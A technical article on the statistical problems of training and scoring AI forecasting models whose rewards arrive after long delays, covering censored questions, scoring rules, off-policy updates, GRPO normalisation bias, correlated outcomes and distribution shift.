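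If the risk per unit of time is constant, the developer can estimate it by dividing the number of events by the total time the questions were open, counting each question only until its event happens. In the example, 100 events over about 949 question-years give a rate λ of 0.105 per year. The chance of an event within five years is then 1 − exp(−5λ), or 41%, which she has recovered after a single year.

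This method assumes that risk is constant, which first-year data cannot test for later years. Lehmann suggests the method for a 2008 forecast of Californian earthquakes over 30 years, which otherwise could not be evaluated until 2038. Constant risk is less plausible for a bill in parliament or a technology under development. The table shows how much depends on this assumption.

| Treatment of the 900 open questions | Implied five-year rate of YES |
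|---|---|
| Discard them | 100% |
| Count them as NO | 10% |
| Assume the risk stays at 10% a year | 41% |
| Assume the risk falls to 5% a year after the first year | 27% |
| Assume the risk rises to 20% a year after the first year | 63% |
| Assume half the events can never happen and the rest have a 20% yearly risk | 34% |

The last four rows all predict 100 events in the first year. A developer who uses such an estimate to reward five-year forecasts is therefore rewarding agreement with her own assumption about years two to five.

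Online advertisers have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. A customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week, while the company wants to update its prediction model tonight. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes an early solution that trains two models together. One estimates the probability p that the customer will ever buy, and the other estimates how long purchases take, using an exponential distribution with rate λ. The probability that a click has led to no purchase after time e is then

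$$(1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda e}$$

Soon after a click, the lack of a purchase is therefore only weak evidence that none will come, but the evidence becomes strong as time passes. The last row of the table uses this model with p set to 0.5. The advertiser discards the delay model after training because whether a purchase happens matters more than when, but a forecaster would have to keep it because the date determines whether an event meets its deadline.

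Later work relaxed the exponential assumption and tried other corrections. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimates the shape of the delay distribution from the data. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes two alternatives. One weights the observed clicks to make up for the missing ones. The other immediately labels every click as a failure, adds a second copy labelled as a success if a purchase follows, and corrects for the false failures in the training loss.

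These methods work well in advertising partly because most purchases come soon after the click, and past clicks show how the delays are distributed. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides the delay into days and groups everything beyond a limit into one final category, on the grounds that late purchases are rare enough to treat as noise. Almost every outcome that matters to a developer interested in ten-year forecasts would fall into that category. *AlphaBet*, which trains on 1,028 Polymarket events, defines its objective only over resolved questions, so it makes no use of open ones.

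### One forecast for several deadlines

Asking a model when an event will happen, rather than whether it will happen by one date, makes better use of the same record. The model gives a cumulative distribution G(t), the probability that the event will have happened by time t. In the five-year example, a good forecast would be 10% by the end of the first year, then 19%, 27%, 34% and 41%. A single answer covers every deadline, and because G(t) never decreases, a later deadline cannot get a lower probability than an earlier one. Mantic's scenario tool already produces such a distribution.

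Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use the standard score for these forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the squared error over all deadlines from zero to a final date τ:

$$\int_0^{\tau} \left[G(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge T\}\right]^2 dt$$

Here T is the time of the event, and the indicator is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. Lower scores are better. Once the event has happened, the whole score can be computed, because the answer for every later deadline is YES. While a question is still open, only the answers for deadlines up to the present are known.

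The developer has to stop the integral at the training date for every question, including those with known event dates. After one year, her one-year deadline then has 100 YES answers and 900 NO answers, which is correct. If she instead used every score as soon as it was available, the original bias would return, even for a forecaster who did not discount later rewards. The five-year deadline would have only YES answers, from the 100 events that had happened, because the other 900 questions would still be open.

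Scored this way, a five-year forecast can earn a reward after one year, but only for its first year. The model gets no direct feedback on its probabilities for years two to five, though these may improve if it learns more about how such events unfold. The extra deadlines also add less data than the same number of questions about separate events would, because twelve monthly answers about one event all depend on a single date.

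### The subjects that resolve quickly

Some events can be checked on a fixed date, such as next quarter's economic growth or tomorrow's rainfall. Others, such as wars, insolvencies and technological breakthroughs, can happen at any time. A question about a fixed-date event always passes the scheduled-date rule if the date falls inside the training window, while a question about a breakthrough passes only if someone gave it a near deadline. The rule therefore corrects the answers but doesn't stop the questions from shifting towards subjects with fixed dates, such as sports matches and data releases.

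The choice of platform also matters. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of the questions in ForecastBench, a live test of AI forecasters. The table shows what share of each platform's questions falls under each main subject.

| Subject | Polymarket (914 questions) | Metaculus (722) | Manifold (372) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| Politics and governance | 21% | 18% | 4% |
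| Economics and business | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Science and technology | 2% | 24% | 18% |
| Security and defence | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Healthcare and biology | Under 1% | 10% | 2% |

Several of the training sets described earlier come from Polymarket, and science and healthcare together make up 2% of the Polymarket questions in this sample. ForecastBench as a whole is skewed differently, with half of its 6,402 questions coming from one database of armed conflicts and following two templates.

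In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 3.29 million market records from Polymarket up to September 2026 and found evidence of a final resolution for 94% of them. The markets are spread very unevenly across subjects. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 3,869 markets on the winners of single basketball games for one analysis, and 76 markets covering 13 monthly figures for another on American consumer price inflation. Inflation is among the most closely watched quantities in economics, but there are at most twelve monthly figures a year.

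The demand for fast results narrows the choice of questions further. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a test that takes 30 Polymarket questions a day from events due to resolve the next day. This shortens the evaluation cycle from a week or more to two or three days, but it would exclude most questions about the effects of a tax reform, for example.

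Developers can use filters to counter the bias toward short-horizon questions. For example, the *Agentic Time Machine* dataset scores questions higher if they concern politics, economics, science or world news, and lower if they are recurring bets on cryptocurrency prices. Such filters remove the least useful short-horizon questions, but they cannot provide answers to questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

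### Questions written to resolve on time

Automated question generators also require answers that arrive quickly, although language models can write questions on any subject and so could correct the mix. When Chandak and colleagues turned news articles into questions, they kept a question only if the article settled it by the day of publication. Their checks rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and 40% of articles yielded no valid question. They then cut the set from 150,500 questions to 62,279, mostly by removing those with numerical answers. An article about a reform still under way, or about the size of its effect, was therefore unlikely to yield a question that was kept.

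Generating questions from later news also selects for certain outcomes before any question is written. Paleka and colleagues point out that reporters write about schools that close but seldom about schools that stay open. They also describe a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. A generator that uses news from late 2025 is unlikely to produce that question, because the company is no longer in the news. The scheduled-date rule doesn't prevent this, because the missing questions never had a date.

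Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* by writing questions before the outcomes were known. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, their system produced 14,073 draft questions from 2,500 pieces of source text. Checks for quality, clarity and duplication left 1,499. Of these, 29% resolved YES, close to Metaculus's usual 30%. A human forecaster carefully checked 100 of the automated resolutions and found four wrong.

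Sport makes up a much smaller share of the set than of Polymarket. Regulatory and policy actions make up 22.5% of the set, and court cases 10%. But Bosse and colleagues list timely resolution as a primary aim and varied time horizons only as a secondary one. The instructions to the system required every question to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A reliable source for the answer had to exist on the last day, and a person had to be able to check it within about ten minutes. The instructions also warned against relying on data that would appear only much later.

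These requirements limit which questions about policy can be included. One of the 1,499 questions is whether the European Union will publish a regulation on recycled plastic in new vehicles by 31 December. The requirements rule out asking whether the regulation would increase recycling. Five hundred of the source texts explained forecasts of company revenues in 2030 and 2035, and the system had to turn these texts into questions about the next three months.

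Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution's announced plan would happen within three months almost always resolved NO. Those answers are correct, and no selection rule would remove them. But suppose a plan has a 3% chance of being completed in any given month. Its chance of completion is 9% within three months and 67% within three years. A model trained only on the three-month questions could score well by learning that announced plans do not happen.

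## Crediting a forecast whose outcome comes later

Once a question has resolved, the developer has to decide which of the model's actions to credit for the reward. A long wait doesn't make this harder by itself. Suppose a model reads a fixed set of articles and gives a 30% chance that a treaty will be in force in two years. The forecast is the model's only decision, so the developer can score it against the outcome as directly as a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Credit becomes hard to assign when many decisions come between an action and the reward, because the reward doesn't show which of them helped.

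GRPO does not address this problem within a single answer. It gives every token the same advantage, which, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* points out, amounts to treating the whole answer as one action. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies a much harder case, in which a model makes decisions for a simulated business over about three months and some consequences appear late. Forecasting agents fall between these two cases. An agent may search for news a dozen times before it answers, keep notes, and revise its forecast repeatedly until the question resolves.

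### What a live system has to store

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the model 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. The model must search the web at least once, and it answers each question four times. The system saves the question, the time, every search with its results, and the final probability. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, gives each saved answer a negative Brier score and updates the model. The update trains on the searches and answers the model wrote, but not on the text of the search results, since the model didn't produce it.

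Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained this way for eight days. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved on the same 500 new questions. Live questions rule out leaked outcomes, but the models could read prediction markets, so they may have improved partly by learning to look up the odds.

Even among next-day questions, an average of 35.65% over five days had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because a source had not published it yet or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discarded these questions without trying again. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful feedback and leave longer delays to future work. Discarding them could also bias the rewards if late answers are more often NO than answers that come on time.

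### Rewards for an older version of the model

On this timetable, the model makes its new forecasts half an hour before it learns from the previous day's. By the time the new forecasts are rewarded, a daily update has already changed the model. With 30-day questions, the gap would be about 30 updates. Researchers call such data off-policy because the answers come from a different policy (way of choosing answers) than the one the developer is updating.

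The update should raise the average reward of the current model's answers, but the stored answers came from an older model that gave them in different proportions. Suppose the old model answered 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half, but the current model answers 0.3 in 80% of cases and 0.7 in 20%. The developer can correct for this by multiplying each stored answer's contribution to the update by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. The answer 0.3 gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and 0.7 gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To compute these weights later, the developer must save either the old model or the probability it gave to each token it wrote.

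The correction is right on average but can make the updates very erratic. The weight of a written answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 600 tokens is 1% more likely under the current model than under the old one, the weight is about 390, and if each is 1% less likely, it is about 0.002. A few old answers can then determine a whole update. The developer also can't learn anything from importance weights about answers that the old model never gave.

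GRPO normally uses a separate ratio for each token and clips it. Turtel and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.2 in their 2025 GRPO experiments. Once a token's ratio passes a limit in the direction the reward favours, the token stops influencing the update. This keeps old answers from dominating, but the update is no longer an exact estimate of what would improve the current model.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, clipping did little harm when the answers were slightly old. The experiment used a toy model that chose one of 99 probabilities for questions from 20 categories. Without division by the standard deviation, the calibration error was 0.002 with one update per batch of answers and 0.005 with ten, even with an extremely tight clipping limit. But these answers were at most ten updates old, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts made hundreds of updates earlier.

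A developer can often avoid using old answers, because she can use the outcome to score any probability, including ones the old model never reported. She can give the stored question and articles to the current model, collect new answers and score them immediately. Replaying the question this way works only if the current model has not learned the outcome in the meantime. If the model chooses its own searches, she also needs a frozen archive that can return results for new queries as of the original date. For a two-year forecast, the question and evidence are therefore more useful to keep than the answer. The newer model may also divide text into different tokens, in which case she could not compute importance weights for the old answers. Neither reweighting old answers nor collecting new ones corrects for changes in the world during the delay.

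### How little one outcome teaches

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.3, and the model's answers include 0.3 and 0.4. If the event doesn't happen, 0.3 scores better by 0.07. If it happens, 0.4 scores better by 0.13. On average 0.3 wins by 0.01, but the difference typically varies by about 0.09 from one question to the next. The developer needs about 84 questions with independent outcomes before the average advantage of the right answer is as large as the chance variation in it. In general, the number is

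$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where p is the true probability and d is the distance between the right answer and the wrong one. Halving the distance makes the required number four times as large. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't help with this, because every answer faces the same outcome. The problem is worst for long horizons, which have the fewest independent outcomes.

Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, because it overfitted severely when it saw questions again after learning their outcomes. With 10,000 Polymarket questions, their best method, ReMax, reduced the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. ReMax is a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average. Using roughly ten times as many questions and averaging seven forecasts lowered the score only to 0.190, and the margins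 of error for 0.199 and 0.190 overlap. Noise may not be the only reason the improvement was so small, since most of the added questions were machine-generated and may have been less useful for training.

Lucky outcomes can reinforce bad writing along with the forecast. Without safeguards, some models in these experiments began to write broken sentences or switch between English and Chinese. The researchers deducted reward for gibberish and for missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

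In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested the effect of noise directly. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, under three kinds of reward. The first depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated an answer of 40 as a 40% chance, drew YES with that probability and NO otherwise, and scored the model against the draw. The third rewarded only correct formatting.

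| Reward | Share of exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the correct answer | About 0.75 |
| Score against a random draw | About 0.65 |
| Correct format only | About 0.675 |

The random draws seem to have worked slightly worse than the format-only reward, which gave no information about the answers. But results with random draws had a standard deviation of 0.025 across runs, so the difference could be chance. The test was also hard, because it gave no credit for near misses and the model saw only 512 examples. By the formula above, telling a 40% chance from a 41% chance would take about 9,600 outcomes.

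Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, giving them a tool to read old versions of Wikipedia articles. These models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise. Training worked better when the targets were the current prices of 512 Polymarket markets. The smallest model's score for agreement with the market rose from −1.66 to −0.42 (the maximum is 0), compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A price is available immediately and varies much less than an outcome, but a model trained on prices learns to reproduce the market's estimates, including its errors.

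In October 2026, Levy added a note that the experiments had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakened the results of training on outcomes. The collapse to 50% is still puzzling, because that division usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%. The successful training runs with thousands of outcomes show that noise doesn't prevent learning. Levy also concludes that models can probably learn from outcomes, but that training on the true probabilities would be orders of magnitude faster.

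### When an early YES counts for more

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a smaller number the longer they take to arrive. A developer could have the same effect by giving old forecasts less weight because they came from an outdated model. Under either practice, a proper scoring rule stops being proper on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, because these questions can resolve YES early but usually resolve NO only at the deadline.

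The best report has the same form as for datasets with missing answers, r = pa/(pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the believed probability. Here a and b are the weights on the scores for YES and NO instead of shares of resolved questions. Suppose the developer discounts rewards by 5% a month, a YES would arrive after two months, and a NO would arrive after ten. The weights are then about 0.9 for YES and 0.6 for NO, and a forecaster who believes the event has a 0.3 chance does best to report 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42) = 0.39. Discounting distorts the forecast only when the delay depends on the answer. If both answers arrived after ten months, the weights would be equal and the best report would be 0.3.

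Hoga and Lehmann show that discounting has this effect on strictly proper scores in general, and extend the result to forecasts of when an event will happen. Suppose an event is certain to happen within five years and is equally likely to happen at any time in that period. A forecaster who discounts rewards at a continuous rate of 10% a year maximizes their expected reward by reporting a 24% chance that the event happens in the first year, when the true chance is 20%.

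The researchers then looked for the bias in human forecasts on Metaculus, which awards points soon after an outcome is known. They compared 775 questions about events with fixed dates with 798 questions that could resolve early only as YES. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date events happened but only 17.1% of the others did. The difference remained after the researchers balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' own forecasts across the two types of question. This fits a preference for early rewards, but people who sincerely expect change to come sooner than it does would produce the same pattern.

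The remedy is to fix the scoring date in advance. If the developer gives every reward at the deadline, even for a YES she has known about for months, the weights are equal and the best report is p again. Hoga and Lehmann observe that cash prizes in Metaculus tournaments can't cause the bias, because forecasters receive them at a fixed time. In training, a fixed date means the developer loses the early feedback. She could keep that feedback by using undiscounted rewards as they arrive, but the surplus of early YES answers would return if training stopped before the deadline.

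### How dividing by the standard deviation shifts the forecast

GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes yes-or-no forecasts towards 0% or 100% because it, too, gives YES and NO different weights. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model's answers cluster closely around 0.7. A small change in the answer changes the Brier score by 0.6 times that amount if the event happens and 1.4 times that amount if it doesn't, so the group's rewards are more than twice as spread out after a NO as after a YES.

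Dividing by the spread gives weights of a = 1/0.6 and b = 1/1.4, and the formula for the best report then gives 0.84 instead of 0.7. Once the model's answers reach 0.84, the weights are even less equal and the best report rises to 0.93. It keeps moving towards 1 as the model's answers follow it. If the true chance is below one half, it moves towards 0.

*AlphaBet* derives the general rule for questions with several possible answers. For a large group of sampled forecasts, training aims at

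$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)}$$

where q(k) is the correct probability of answer k given the evidence the model has found, σ_k is the spread of the rewards if k turns out to be right, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With more than two answers, the division doesn't always cause overconfidence. It can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another.

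In the toy experiment in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, models trained with the division settled on the lowest or highest probability available. Their calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions were on the right side of 50% equally often, so a developer who tracked only that would not notice the worse calibration. The same thing happened when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene experiments, where the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. *AlphaBet* reports the same pattern for world events. The division made forecasts worse whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, but it didn't significantly change how often the top answer was right.

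### Scoring several forecasts with one outcome

Since outcomes are scarce, a developer can use each one to score several forecasts. In *AlphaBet*, a model forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves. On each date it searches a news archive that ends on that day, reads articles, runs any calculations it needs, and reports a probability for every possible answer. Each forecast is then scored separately against the eventual outcome. Scoring them separately is sound even though they share an outcome, because the best report on each date is still the correct probability given the news available then.

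The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, on 3,965 event-date pairs from 1,028 Polymarket events. For comparison, they trained another version on one date per event, with the dates spread evenly over the early, middle and late parts of the questions' lifetimes. They tested both versions on 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo and 343 forecasting questions from FutureX. The Brier scores again run from 0 to 2.

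| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score on Forecast-Dojo | Top answer correct on Forecast-Dojo | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, no notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |
| Trained on several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |

Training on several dates helped most with the earliest forecasts. On Forecast-Dojo, it improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of resolution, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at seven to fourteen days, and 0.072 beyond fourteen days. Early forecasts may have more room to improve, since late news often settles the answer. The version trained on several dates also saw almost four times as many different situations, so the gain may come partly from more varied practice. The method is still just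 as useful to a developer who has run out of resolved questions, but these results provide no evidence about horizons of many months.

The reward for each forecast depends on both the model's searches and its final probability. Suppose the articles a model finds support a probability of 0.6. In half of these cases, all the available news together would support 0.8, and in the other half it would support 0.4. If the model reports 0.5, it loses an average of 0.04 on the ordinary Brier score for yes-or-no questions by missing articles and 0.01 by misjudging the ones it found. The reward contains only the total, so it doesn't show whether the model should search better or reason better.

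To separate these effects, the researchers collected the articles the model found before and after training and gave them to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any. Training therefore improved the use of evidence much more than the search for it. This would be expected if a reward shared among a dozen searches gives little information about any one of them, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

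The notebook was supposed to help the model build on its earlier work. After each forecast, the model wrote down its current belief, the open questions and the evidence so far, and it read these notes on the next date. But training rewarded each date separately. Suppose that on 1 November the model notes that a court ruling is due on the 18th, and the note leads to a much better forecast on the 20th. Training credits the note only for the forecast of 1 November, which it didn't improve, and credits the better forecast to whatever the model did on the 20th.

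*AlphaBet* suggests this missing credit as a plausible reason the notebook didn't help. Another possible reason is that the model could find the old articles again, so the notes added little. The Forecast-Dojo scores with and without the notebook differ by only 0.004, far less than their margins of error, so they aren't evidence that the notes did harm.

A developer could credit a note with the rewards of all later forecasts on the same event. Those rewards also depend on later searches and notes, so the signal for any one note would be weak. Another option is temporal-difference learning, which treats the next forecast as a stand-in for the outcome. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* describes a more direct comparison for its simulated business. The researchers replay a run up to a chosen day and let the model continue four times from there, with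 the same history and the same future random events. Any difference in reward then comes from what the model did after that day.

With a frozen news archive, a developer could do something similar for a notebook. She would have the model write several notes on 1 November, continue from each, and compare the resulting 20 November forecasts. This would show which note was most useful for that event, but she would have to generate many more answers, and the ranking would still depend on a single outcome.

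## When the world changes before the reward arrives

A reward that arrives after two years shows what worked two years ago. Suppose a model forecasts whether a government's bills will pass, and the government then loses its majority. By the time the outcomes are known, new ministers are in office, fewer bills pass, and users mostly ask about coalition talks. Outdated facts, changed frequencies and new kinds of question each affect training differently, and reading current news helps the model with some more than others. Replay has the same problem because it trains the model on past questions, while users ask about later ones.

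### Stale facts, shifted frequencies and new questions

The model may have relied on a particular minister's support when it reasoned about a bill. If the bill passes, the reward strengthens that reasoning along with the rest of the answer, even if the minister has since resigned. Retrieving news helps most with this kind of change, since the model can learn the new minister's name from one article. Chandak and colleagues found that five news excerpts per question raised the accuracy of various models by 9–18%.

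A change in how often questions resolve YES is harder to correct. Suppose 35% of the training questions resolved YES, but only 20% do so after the government loses its majority. A model that still answers 0.35 every time has an expected Brier score of (0.35 − 0.20)² + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.1825. Answering 0.20 would score 0.16, which is 0.0225 better. The best training method in the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues improved the Brier score by only 0.016 using 10,000 Polymarket questions.

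A model that distinguishes between bills has to change some forecasts more than others. If the evidence about each bill is as informative as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, here (0.20/0.80)/(0.35/0.65) = 0.46. A forecast of 50% should fall to 32%, and one of 10% to 5%.

News helps less with this, because articles report that a bill failed but seldom what share of bills fail. The developer could state the current rate in the prompt, but models may not adjust by the right amount. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers told models how common one of two answers was before the models judged individual texts. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, adjusted by 6–51% of the reference amount. After further training, five of six model families adjusted too much. The task was not forecasting, and some of the excess came from a general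 tendency towards extreme answers. For five-year questions, the developer also has no current rate to state, because observing one takes five years.

A different mix of questions can change the overall frequency of YES resolutions even if the frequency within each type of question stays the same. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) breaks down 40 ForecastBench questions by the Wikipedia article behind them. None of the 20 questions about new vaccines resolved YES, while 4 of the 15 about chess rankings and all 5 about world records did, so the overall rate was 22.5%. With 5 questions about vaccines and 20 about world records, it would have been 60%.

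When the mix of questions changes before rewards arrive, the delay does little harm if the model has learned a separate frequency for each kind of question, but it misleads the model if it has learned only the overall rate. Retrieval cannot show what users will ask next, but a question's wording usually shows what kind it is, so the model can choose among the frequencies it has learned without any news.

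### How many outcomes one year provides

A developer also has to find out whether a frequency has really changed, and a year of outcomes may contain too little information for that. A recession or a change of government affects many questions at once. If n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For independent outcomes it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes whose average would be equally noisy:

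$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes, 200 questions have an effective sample size of 200/10.95, or about 18. The correlation is an invented figure, and it would be hard to notice in any one pair: two events with a 20% chance each would both happen 4.8% of the time instead of 4%. But the effect adds up over the 19,900 pairs that 200 questions form. More questions from the same year hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which is 20 here.

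With 18 effective outcomes, a YES rate of 20% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 200 independent outcomes. The difference in YES rate between two such years has a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the fall from 35% to 20%. The developer therefore could not tell a lasting change from one unusual year. The correlation also limits training. In the earlier example, telling a forecast of 0.3 from one of 0.4 took about 84 independent outcomes, and at this correlation a single year could not provide the equivalent, however many questions were added.

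Long horizons make this worse. Questions stay open through more of the same events, which tends to raise the correlation between questions, and fewer separate periods fit into the training window.

| Questions | Correlation within each period | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 year-long questions about the same year | 0.05 | 18 |
| 2,000 year-long questions about the same year | 0.05 | 20 |
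| 200 year-long questions about the same year | 0.10 | 10 |
| 200 one-month questions, 20 in each of ten months | 0.05 | 103 |

The last row assumes that the ten months are unrelated, so 103 is an upper limit.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. The forecast dates have to move along with the resolution dates, so that an event such as the 2024 American election is uncertain in only one period. Testing one-year questions on three separate periods therefore takes three years.

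### Training in date order or shuffled

A developer who expects the frequencies of events to change might train on questions in date order, so that the most recent outcomes influence the model last. Chandak and colleagues trained one version on questions sorted by resolution date and another on the same questions in random order, and found no notable difference. They report this in a single sentence without scores.

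For a developer with about a year of questions, this is a reason not to sort them by date. But the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers made such decisions using 207 questions from July 2025, and an accuracy of about 20% on that many questions has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Their final run also went through the data five times. If the sorted run did the same, it returned to questions from January 2024 after training on outcomes up to April 2025, so only its first pass was truly in date order.

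Most of the answers were also names or places, so there was no overall YES rate to go out of date. The training outcomes covered 16 months, and the July questions came only three months later, so the comparison provides no evidence about mixing recent outcomes with those from several years ago.

### Accuracy as models age

The researchers also split OpenForecaster's 302 test questions by month of resolution, from May to August 2025. The models' accuracy fell gradually each month, but the trained models remained more accurate than their untrained versions throughout. The benefit of training therefore lasted at least four months after the last outcome used in training.

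Every question came with news up to a month before it resolved, so the time between the latest news and the outcome stayed about the same. This makes aging knowledge a plausible cause of the decline. But the later questions may have been harder, and only 47 of them resolved in August, too few to measure accuracy to within a few points.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured a longer decline in models that are now several generations old. They tested the models on 31,510 questions from Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from each day's news, covering January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

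Much of this decline reflects missing knowledge rather than weaker forecasting skill, because most of the models' training data covered the early events. The results after the knowledge cutoffs are less consistent. GPT-4's accuracy on four-option questions fell by 4.2% per year before its cutoff and 18.5% per year after it, but on yes-or-no questions the decline slowed from 5.8% to 2.0% per year. GPT-3.5 had the earliest reported cutoff, in September 2021. Its accuracy on four-option questions fell from 50.4% in 2021 to 41.5% in 2023, then rose to 43.1% in 2024, which doesn't suggest a steady loss of skill.

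Retrieval helped when the news was recent, although accuracy still declined over the five years. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its cutoff than with no articles. When models could read the article containing the answer, accuracy was about 90% but still declined for most of them. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date.

Another possible explanation is that the questions changed when the researchers switched to newer models for writing them in late 2024. The quality of Daily Oracle's questions is also a concern, because they include the one about the Detroit trash can and the yes-or-no questions that weak classifiers could answer.

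The benchmark cannot show the effect of a shifting YES rate because the researchers told the question-writing model to balance YES and NO answers. They also evaluated general models that had not been trained on forecasts, so the five years of data provide no evidence about how long the benefits of such training last.

### How well models update on news

Retrieval keeps a forecast current only if the model revises it in response to the news. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying events in order. An agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions, which resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. Each simulated day brings new articles and the answers to any questions that have resolved. The agent chooses what to search for and which forecasts to revise. Its parameters do not change, so it can learn only from what it reads and the notes it keeps.

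GPT 5.5 was the best of the agents. The researchers measured how often its most probable answer was right under three conditions.

| News available to GPT 5.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing published after the first day | 17.9% |
| New articles each day, with forecasts revised along the way | 24.8% |
| Each question asked afresh the day before it resolves | 31.2% |

Daily news closed about half of the gap between having no new information and starting fresh. Poor updating doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, because an agent that answers one question at a time can also give each question more attention.

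Another experiment isolated the effect of old forecasts by starting five agents from the same set of poor forecasts, made by the weakest of them. The agents could see that their scores were negative, but by the end none had reached zero, the score an agent could get by making no forecasts at all. Some agents also treated guesses in their own notes as facts. For a question that stays open for months, it may therefore be better to ask for a forecast from scratch than to have an agent keep revising its old one. The simulation lasts 88 days, so it cannot show how agents would handle notes that are several years old.

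*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares the change in a model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's for each of 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later headline. The six models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, generally changed their forecasts too little. When they stated their confidence, they matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in only 22–35% of cases. When asked for the direction instead, the best model was right 49% of the time. Giving it the earlier headlines as well lowered this to 44%.

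The scale probably explains some of the disagreement. The models answered in whole numbers from 1 to 10, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. If the crowd moved from 62% to 64%, a model that reasonably stayed at 6 would have counted as wrong. The results also measure agreement with people, not with outcomes, and larger agents seem to update better. In *FutureSim*, GPT 5.5's forecasts about Nepal's next prime minister closely followed the Polymarket price with a slight lag. Yuan and colleagues still give developers a reason to test whether a trained forecaster responds to news, but they compared one forecast before a headline with one after it, which is weak evidence of how a model would handle years of gradual change.

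### Keeping the training current

The simplest response to a changing world is to write new questions. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 creating their training set and used roughly 1,000 hours on H100 processors for the final run. Repeating this every few months would bring in recent frequencies and topics, but it would also strengthen the bias towards short horizons, because a question is usable only after it resolves. If the government lost its majority three months ago, every usable question that opened since then has a horizon of three months or less.

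A developer could keep the old questions but give recent ones more weight. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. It finds that the language of web text shifts over time, that models generalize best between neighbouring periods, and that recent test results predict later performance better than an average over all periods. But these results concern general language models, not rewards for forecasts.

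Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a question's weight halves for every three months since it opened. Twelve equal monthly batches carry about as much information as eight unweighted ones, even if all outcomes are independent. A question that took nine months to resolve must have opened at least nine months ago, so its weight is at most one eighth of a new question's.

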